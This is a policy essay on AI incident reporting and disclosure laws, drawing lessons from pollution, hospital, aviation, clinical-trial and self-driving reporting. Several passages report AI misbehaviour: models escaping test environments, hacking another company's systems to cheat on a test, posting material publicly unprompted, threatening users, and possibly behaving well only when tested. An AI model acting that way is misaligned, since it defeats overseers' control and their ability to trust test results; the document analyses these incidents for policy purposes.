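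In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell criticize people who would postpone even collecting reports until somebody has shown that AI is dangerous. They cite a letter in which several members of Congress told Governor Newsom that they opposed SB 1047 because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties.

They reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks, partly because companies decide what to reveal. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind the problem. Researchers also study what they can measure. Training a language model not to insult an ethnic group is fairly easy, and so is checking the result, but models trained this way still show subtler biases in the words and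 ideas they associate with different groups. Even tests designed to measure harmlessness often track a model's general ability.

A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings. Someone who insisted on observed harm before acting would have found no reason to stop the tenth launch.

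Other biases come from who does the research. Western researchers tend to think about fairness in terms of race and gender, and may overlook caste, which matters greatly in India. A review of 100 influential machine learning papers found that they emphasized performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. Technology companies also employ or fund much of the field. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell compare this to the tobacco industry's involvement in health research, and quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence".

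The measurement argument is the most persuasive of these, since it would hold even if every researcher were honest and independent. The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can use calls for more evidence to delay regulation, but it cannot establish that a particular person who calls for more evidence is doing so.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which includes duties to disclose and test. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly, because the rule produces the missing information. They propose 15 goals, which can be grouped by what each would reveal.

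| What officials would learn | Goals |
|---|---|
| Which systems exist and what they are for | Registration of frontier models, released or not; basic facts and intended behavior; computing resources |
| How dangerous the systems are | Developers' own risk assessments; independent risk assessments |
| What precautions developers take | Plans to reduce risks; security measures; shutdown procedures |
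| What happens once people use the systems | Monitoring reports after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Whether the developers' accounts are true and their precautions adequate | Government AI institutes; access to the documents, redacted for the public; comparison of developers' documents in court; whistleblower protections |

These measures would improve different parts of the illustrative model. Independent assessments and whistleblowers make a real danger more likely to come to light, and they may also expose false alarms. Prompt incident reports shorten the wait for evidence. Allowing a judge to compare a careless developer's records with those of its competitors would instead strengthen the "race to the top".

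In February 2025 Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell judged that the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 goals and that the United States had met one, by having a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they compared had given courts the power to compare documents. The state laws have since met several more of the goals, but none requires companies to register models before release, so officials may not know which systems to ask about.

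### The case against moving early

Opponents of early rules worry that mistakes will last. Bommasani and colleagues, who favor disclosure, acknowledge that early policy choices can shape a technology's development for a long time. The same concern applies to reporting rules, because the reporting form determines what officials look for. New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, so if California defined a critical safety incident badly, three legislatures now have to correct the definition.

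Some evidence suggests that even the prospect of legal change can discourage innovation. Gans cites research which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. This is a reason for caution about liability, but a weaker one for caution about disclosure, which costs a company far less than paying damages.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing law until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. This test is sensible for a ban but harder to apply to a reporting rule, because measuring the added danger requires much of the information that the companies hold.

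Compliance also costs money. A company needs lawyers and safety specialists to write a framework and assess a model, and that expense does not shrink in proportion to revenue, so it is trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars but may be serious for a start-up. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell answer that process rules cost far less than substantive ones and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding things on their list. They offer no cost estimates, and their examples are all large companies. The American states spare smaller developers the heavier duties, but officials then learn little about how these developers assess danger.

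Developers may also fear that their disclosures will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, which is what evidence is supposed to do. They are right that a democracy should not hide facts from itself to avoid acting on them, but people can draw the wrong lesson from a true report. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's systems, Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. A costly rule based on a misunderstood incident would count as a false alarm in the model, even though the incident was real.

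### Which dangers give warning?

Collecting evidence first can work only if people can notice the danger before the worst of it happens. This is possible for some AI risks, such as fraud and cyberattacks, which happen often and vary in size. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* reports many incidents, rapid growth and strong evidence for both. Officials can count the incidents, compare methods and see whether a safeguard helps. Victims suffer real losses, but officials can learn from each case while most of the possible harm is still avoidable.

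Evidence about other risks comes mainly from modeling, controlled laboratory studies and theory, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A biological attack is the clearest example. Experts warn that AI is lowering the skill needed to design a pathogen, but the first successful attack might be the catastrophe. Warning would have to come from evaluations or failed attempts, so a law triggered by incidents would come too late. If the reports never reveal the danger in time, the only choices in the model are to act now or never.

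Loss of control, in which AI systems act against the people who are supposed to direct them, falls somewhere between. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recounts that for years people dismissed predictions of it as hypothetical, and some security experts thought policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Then OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. The damage was limited, and *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the security think tank CNAS, treats the incident as a chance to learn before a worse one. Later warnings may be harder to see. If models become better at behaving well only in tests, a record without incidents would be weak evidence of safety, and Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that no news is good news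 would fail for the models that matter most.

Human extinction is the limiting case. Bostrom (2002) argues in *Existential Risks* that trial and error cannot work there because nobody would be left to learn from the error. People therefore cannot wait for the disaster itself to supply the evidence, but they can still learn from tests and smaller failures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of whether researchers could stage controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warnings. Two skeptics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, wrote in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from human-level AI. If they are right, neither those who want to wait nor those who want to act can say whether such a risk falls inside the range where learning first is the best choice.

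Even a clear warning helps only if there is time to act on it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what would happen if AI systems that do AI research built better systems, which then did the research even faster. Governments would have much less time to adapt, and more of the harm could happen before a new rule took effect.

People also have to notice the warning. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed, deep in a 244-page system card, that its Claude Mythos Preview model had broken out of a restricted environment and, without instructions, posted material on public websites. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that policymakers ignored this and several other signals before July, when the companies stressed that the incidents were serious. A legislature that collects evidence before acting learns no more from a disclosure that nobody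 notices than from a report that missed the danger.

Governments can also prepare for the wrong version of a danger they correctly foresaw. Pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses this example to argue that states should decide, well before a threshold is crossed, who will respond and with what authority, expertise and money. Those decisions would help in many crises, including ones that no company had predicted in its reports.

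## Why do people who disagree about AI risk both support disclosure?

In the illustrative model, a legislator who put the risk at 5% had no use for reports, and one who put it at 50% had no reason to wait for them. Yet people who disagree by about that much have repeatedly signed the same disclosure proposals.

### Proposals from opposing camps

About two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) for TIME. Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI and now ran the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They still disagreed about the bill, but both thought that people outside the companies knew too little to judge whether a law was needed, and so might pass "clueless laws" or fail to act when they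 should.

They proposed four measures. A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, without revealing how it achieved it, and a government body could make the announcement to keep the company anonymous. The company would also publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. Third, it would publish a safety case, its argument that a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. Scientists could criticize the safety case, but no regulator would have to approve it. The fourth measure was protection for whistleblowers, which California's SB 53 later included, though that law lets a company wait until it releases a model to disclose a new capability.

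In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, April 2025), the Princeton skeptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support disclosure for a different reason. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to adopt new tools. Since they see no sound way to estimate the odds of catastrophe, they want governments to prefer policies that help whichever forecast proves right. These "no regret" policies include transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. They also want governments to treat gathering evidence as a policy goal in its own right. They complain that very little is known about how criminals use AI and that public incident databases mostly contain what journalists found newsworthy.

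That same month Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. Kokotajlo told Lawfare it was the group's best guess at the most likely course of events. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and failed to find any. That November the two camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, working from a first draft by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate systems during and after training, and that outside researchers need legal protection. They also agreed that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and that information about new capabilities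 and safety incidents should quickly reach the public.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) was the proposal with the most commercial interest behind it. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it and release a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so that existing whistleblower laws would cover employees who exposed the lie. Anthropic noted that people disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe, and argued that disclosure would help policymakers decide whether they need further rules. The company already published such documents, so the law would have required little change from it while stopping competitors from abandoning the practice.

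The coalition is narrower than the number of documents suggests. Kokotajlo signed two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor signed two, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, now works with Narayanan and Kapoor. But it extends beyond these people, and Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* counts the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio as a member.

### Why each side expects to gain

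Suppose one legislator sees a 50% chance that the risk is real and another sees a 5% chance. Both accept the earlier assumption that reports raise an alarm in half of the cases where the risk is real and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. The worried legislator then expects a 30% chance of an alarm, and the skeptic expects a 12% chance.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, an alarm would raise the skeptic's estimate from 5% to 21%, and a report without one would lower it to about 3%. Based on how likely she thinks an alarm is, the worried legislator expects the skeptic's estimate to rise to 8% on average. The skeptic, doing the same calculation for her, expects her estimate to fall from 50% to 41% on average. Each can therefore sincerely expect the reports to bring the other's view closer to their own.

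This also explains why the worried legislator supports reporting even though the model implies she should act at once. She can't pass a strict rule without the skeptic's vote, so the alternative to reporting is no rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the numbers, but their argument doesn't depend on them. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If so, anyone who wants restrictions has to produce public evidence first, and disclosure supplies some of that evidence while restricting very little. They also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. Ball and Kokotajlo similarly say transparency has less downside than other regulation.

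The two camps should expect the reports to show different things. If *AI 2027* is right, summaries of internal use will show AI systems doing more and more of the companies' research, and each new model will be a larger improvement than the one before. It would be evidence against the paper's forecast if AI did nearly all of that research for several years and progress stayed steady.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays outside the laboratory to limit what better models can do. If they are right, the reports should show impressive test scores alongside slow adoption and misuse that defenders can contain. They say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. In the joint statement, they also accept that their view will have failed if, within a decade, companies develop and deploy AI that matches top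 humans at virtually everything.

Disclosures under current laws would settle only part of this dispute. The American state laws keep the summaries of internal use confidential. They also do not require anyone to report how fast hospitals or businesses adopt AI or how often defenders stop an attack, the evidence Narayanan and Kapoor need most.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit that will gather some of the evidence about AI risk. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They take AI's potential seriously but expect human organizations to determine how quickly it changes things. STABL will study AI's benefits and harms in use and repeatedly test whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the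 first such test, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

### Where the agreement ends

Both camps endorse independent audits. Illinois has auditors check whether a company kept its promises. The joint statement's signatories go further and want auditors to evaluate whether the AI systems themselves are safe, but they don't say what should happen if an auditor concludes that a system is dangerous.

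In June 2026, eleven months after its transparency proposal, Anthropic declared in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". In the full framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that large developers publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator publicly review it. If the developer or the evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could prevent abuse of this power by requiring the agency to go to court, or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second safeguard, the evaluator's finding could determine whether a company may release its next model.

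Kapoor and Narayanan oppose rules of roughly this kind in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), though they list transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers as common ground. They want strong justification for measures that act on anticipated harm, restrict companies for what criminals might do, or bypass the normal democratic process. They worry about licenses and approval for each release because the techniques for building AI are widely known and openly available models trail the best ones by only months. A government that tried to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore have to keep tightening its controls. They would rather build resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find flaws in their software.

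The *AI 2027* group doubts that such defenses will be enough. Its members believe that once AI systems greatly exceed human abilities, other methods of control will probably fail unless researchers have solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act on human values. That belief is a reason to limit development until alignment is solved. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favor more competition and open releases, though they concede that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

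### How much evidence would be enough?

The two legislators could still disagree after reading the same report. Suppose 30% of the possible loss has occurred by the time the report arrives. A strict rule would impose a loss of 30 units and could now prevent a loss of at most 70, so it is worth adopting if the probability of the risk is above 43%. An alarm would raise the worried legislator's estimate of that probability to 83% and the skeptic's to 21%, so they would vote differently. A second, independent alarm would raise the skeptic's estimate to 57%, enough for him to support the rule. A report without an alarm would lower the worried legislator's estimate to 36%, and she would no longer support the rule.

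In this case, each of them can say what would change their vote. Real disputes are harder because people also disagree about how reliable the reports are. A skeptic who thinks companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products will learn almost nothing from an alarming report, and neither will a worried reader learn much from a report that raises no alarm if they think models behave well only when they recognize a test.

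AI's ability to find security flaws has already produced such a dispute. Anthropic argues for stronger rules by pointing out that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that language models have improved the search for flaws, but they doubt that the improvement justifies extraordinary measures, because automated tools have outperformed people at this for years and defenders came to rely on them. Both sides accept that the models find flaws but differ on whether attackers or defenders will gain more, which a developer's test results can't show.

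*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. The joint statement's signatories ended by calling for measurements that could show in advance which of the two futures they expect is coming, and said they were working on some. Until they agree on these measurements, and on how a government should respond to a given result, they agree on collecting evidence but not on how to use it.

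### The objection that disclosure is too weak

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, argued in November 2025 that SB 53 was a good first step but would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal law. It identified four gaps:

- Verification: nobody systematically checks whether a company keeps its commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
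- Standards: a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant.
- Updating: California can amend a law fairly easily, but Congress may take years even when its members agree, so a federal agency would need the power to revise definitions and reporting duties.
- Emergency response: a company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under the law to reduce it.

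However, SB 53 does require a company to keep any promise in its own framework to reduce such a risk, at least until the company revises the framework.

The audits in Illinois and the rule-writing power of New York's new office will fill some of these gaps. ARI had also pointed to the legislature's original version of New York's RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. The governor signed a version much closer to California's law, so the problem of standards remains. In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, and several bills in Congress would go beyond disclosure.

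ARI's argument is strongest against a federal law that would replace state laws with disclosure requirements alone. Congress might leave such a law unchanged for a decade, and states would lose the power to act on what the reports revealed. The argument is weaker against starting with disclosure, because ARI also wants the reports.

Another complaint is that the reports cover too little. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR must justify in advance each piece of company information they want to publish. The essay argues that publishing all of the companies' research would make rules much easier to design and enforce. But competitors and hostile governments would also read the research.

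### Costs and a patchwork of state laws

Companies also object that complying with many different state laws is wasteful. In December 2025 Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, asked for a federal transparency standard to make the rules consistent nationwide. By June 2026 it wanted Congress to override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own new framework.

The patchwork is modest so far because the three state laws are so similar. Narayanan and Kapoor even see an advantage in having several regulators, because one regulator's mistake need not be repeated everywhere. The best arrangement for learning may be common definitions with different methods of checking, which is close to what California, New York and Illinois now have. The expense for smaller companies is a more serious objection. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have exempted them, with possible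 cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital.

### Can a state make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and courts apply that protection to companies. Libertarians also worry about officials' power over AI companies. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish these companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression.

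Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three tests that a court may apply to a disclosure law:

- Strict scrutiny: the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Few laws survive.
- *Central Hudson*, an intermediate test for commercial speech: the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
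- *Zauderer*, the most lenient: the disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

Judges used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. In 2018 the Supreme Court rejected a California law that required crisis pregnancy centers to make disclosures about their services, because abortion was a controversial subject. Companies have since argued that many other subjects are controversial too. Federal courts have struck down cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a warning about radiation from cell phones.

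The same court's 2024 ruling in *X Corp. v. Bonta* is a greater threat to AI laws. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and similar content. A district court let the law stand under *Zauderer*, according to the opinion on FindLaw, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. The judges objected that each company would have to reveal "its policy opinion about contentious issues" (quoted in Goldman, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*). AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024) welcomed the ruling as a victory for free speech. But the judges also suggested that a state could require a company to publish policies it already had. In another case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a law that made online services report on risks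 to children, because it required them to give opinions about which content was harmful.

The first major test for AI concerns AB 2013, California's law on training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and on March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He reasoned that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient one and warned that xAI might still win. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends free speech, took California's side in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later.

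A Ninth Circuit climate ruling on November 9, 2026 may indicate which disclosure requirements the court will allow. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Companies can measure the emissions they must still report fairly directly, while the blocked reports depend much more on estimates and predictions.

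Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect the disclosures to a product that people use, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. Much of SB 53 fits this advice. A safety framework is the company's policy in its own words, and an incident report consists mainly of facts. Developers can also redact trade secrets, which LawAI considers a safeguard against claims that the state has taken their property, though redaction may make the disclosures less informative.

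Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more open to legal challenge because, like the blocked reports on children, they contain judgments about a disputed danger. California could reply that the summaries concern a product's physical dangers and that the company is only summarizing an assessment it has already made. A standard risk scale that every developer had to use would make the reports much easier to compare, but California would have more trouble defending it, because a company could argue that the state was forcing it to describe its product in the government's terms.

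## What have reporting duties produced in other fields?

For decades, companies have reported pollution, hospitals have reported medical harm, and pilots have reported near misses to American agencies. Bommasani and colleagues want a similar system for harm from AI, and expect existing regulators could deal with many of the problems it uncovered. Some of the older systems helped produce safety rules that are still in force, while others collected very little, even though the written duties looked just as strict.

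### Pollution figures from the polluters

In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Factories that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much of it they released into the air, water and soil. The EPA publishes the figures, but this law does not limit the releases. According to the EPA's *2006 TRI Public Data Release*, 22,880 facilities reported 4.25 billion pounds of releases for 2006.

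Factories report each chemical on a standard form, so a newspaper can quickly rank the polluters in its county. The first figures came out in 1989, and the economist James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that the publicly traded companies covered lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. This gave companies a good reason to report lower figures the next year. Because the law lets them estimate their releases, they could do so by changing their estimation method as well as by polluting less.

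*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions companies reported with the concentrations EPA monitors measured, to check whether the air had become cleaner. When companies reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops. The two would not match perfectly even if the reports were accurate, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report.

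Their second test used Benford's law, which says that in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, the digit *d* comes first with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). That is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. People who guess or invent numbers tend to use the digits more evenly. If the monitors' readings for a chemical showed a similar decline from low to high first digits, the companies' figures should have shown one too. For lead and nitric acid, which the EPA regulated heavily, they did not. Crude estimates and rounding could produce the same result as dishonesty, but the figures would be a poor basis for a rule in either case.

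Missing reports seem to have been a smaller problem. Minnesota searched for companies that had failed to report and found many, but Brehm and Hamilton (1996) showed that most were minor polluters whose releases hardly changed the totals. EPA staff also look for suspicious reports. EPA's *TRI Data Quality* lists signs such as a sudden large change, the same quantities for more than two years, or figures that conflict with what the facility told another EPA program.

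The EPA put the inventory to use quickly. In 1991 it asked companies to halve their releases of 17 priority chemicals by 1995 and used the inventory to track progress. The companies reported meeting the target a year early. In December 2006 the agency loosened the reporting requirements, letting more facilities file a short form without quantities. *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a report by Congress's investigative office, the GAO, warned about the loss of information, and Congress reversed the change in 2009.

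### The harm that hospitals missed

Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, must track medical errors and analyze their causes. In 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia also required them to report certain serious events. The inspector general of the US health department has twice measured how much harm these systems record. Reviewers read the medical records of a national sample of patients, identified every case in which care had caused harm, and checked whether the hospital had recorded it.

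HHS OIG's 2012 report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that these systems had captured 14% of harm events among patients discharged in October 2008. Another 61% went unreported because staff did not think they were reportable. The remaining 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

The second study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, appeared in July 2025 and covered patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals missed 49% of the harm events, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had caught another 16%. So hospitals caught between 35% and 51%. Some of the increase from the earlier 14% may come from a broader measure, because the second study also counted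 events that hospitals had caught with other surveillance systems.

Hospitals were no more likely to catch severe harm than temporary harm. This undermines the common assumption that incident reporting systems catch serious events even if they miss minor ones.

Few of the events that hospitals did catch led to changes. The inspector general had enough information to assess how hospitals responded to 48 of the 94 in the sample. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48 and made changes after 11.

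Hospitals reported even fewer patient harm events to regulators. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events, and they reported five. Hospitals reported only one of the eight events they were required to report to states, and two of the other seven had contributed to a patient's death. Some hospitals failed to report events because they misunderstood the definitions. One did not report an infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

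The sample is small, but an earlier study by the same office had a similar result, with hospitals reporting three of the 35 events that states required them to report. The follow-up has also been slow. In 2012 the two responsible agencies agreed to create a list of potentially reportable events. Thirteen years later HHS OIG found hospitals still using narrow definitions of harm and asked the agencies to agree on common ones. It lists none of its four 2025 recommendations as implemented and has already closed one.

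### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In October 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to that crash.

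The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first collected reports itself, in 1975. But it also punishes pilots, and it recognized that this would make them less likely to trust the program, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. Within a year, it handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone.

Reporting to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or a license suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. The *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the exceptions: crimes, accidents, violations that reveal incompetence, and pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. The immunity therefore covers honest mistakes that did no serious damage, which are the easiest events to keep quiet about.

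Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They may telephone the reporter for details. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved and destroy the original. If a report describes a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a confusing marking near a runway. The program received about 8,800 reports a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in total and sent about 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

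NASA also says the reports considerably influenced the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential activity in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight, and contributed to early work on collision avoidance systems. NASA runs the program, so it is not a neutral judge, but it concedes that nobody can count how many accidents the reports have prevented.

The FAA warns users of the database that most of the reports are unverified and that they cover only some of the events of their kind. It considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards, such as a confusing chart, which a single report can reveal. But it advises against using them to measure trends. The number of reports can't establish whether flying became safer over a year, because pilots may have become more willing to submit them.

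Even good reports don't help unless somebody acts on them. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. According to Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the collision, pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes there in less than five years through a program that airlines run (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Other reporting systems, including NASA's, contained more such reports.

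Radar and other tracking data showed far more encounters. Helicopters and airplanes passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 390 times a month. Most of those encounters were probably harmless, so a stricter measure is fairer to the pilots. On two helicopter routes, aircraft came within 500 feet of each other 5.6 times a month, or 67 times a year, nearly four times the number of close calls in the airline program.

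The FAA had all of these sources and missed the danger. One of its automated systems flagged 874 events around the airport in three years, but reviewers looked mainly for broken rules and did not classify any of the events as a near midair collision. An NTSB investigator said managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad, according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) faults the FAA for doing too little analysis and failing to act in time. Since the crash, the FAA has used tracking data to look for similar conflicts around the country.

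### Duties that went unenforced

A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many American clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of collecting the main data. A standard form covers patients, outcomes and side effects. Sponsors must also register a trial near its start and name the outcomes they plan to measure, so anyone can see which results are missing.

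*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used the registry to check 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% overall, including late reports. Drug and device companies did much better than universities and hospitals. Reporting had improved since an earlier study (Anderson and colleagues, 2015), which found that 13% of trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 were reported on time. The 2020 paper found no further improvement after mid-2018.

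The Food and Drug Administration can fine a clinical trial's sponsor more than $10,000 for each day that its results are late. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in April 2021, and had not fined anyone before then. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined 72 trials that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded or run, and found that about half had not reported their results properly. NIH had kept funding some of the researchers responsible.

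New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws to require audits of AI systems. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the audit. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75.

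For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the audits and job candidate notices required by New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, but could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have read the definition narrowly, or may be ignoring the law. Publishing also carries a risk, since an audit that reveals a disparity could help a rejected candidate sue.

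New York City relied mostly on complaints to find violations and received two complaints in two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

California agencies at first reported no high-risk automated decision systems to the state. A year later they reported six, including one that the prison system had used for at least a decade (Johnson, *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, CalMatters, June 2026). The state attributed the increase to closer questioning. However, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes follow-up interviews only with agencies that had reported a system, and those interviews could not have exposed an agency that wrongly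 reported none.

### Crashes and disengagements

Of these cases, self-driving cars are the most similar to frontier AI, because a few companies make them and update the software often. Two reporting duties covering self-driving cars have had very different results.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each year how many miles they drove and how many times the car or its safety driver switched off the automation for safety reasons. The state calls each such event a disengagement. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,000 miles. Few people concluded that Baidu had the better car. Each company chose its own roads and judged which disengagements counted, and a company could improve its score by driving on easy streets or telling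 its drivers to intervene later. Waymo said the figures gave no useful insight into its system.
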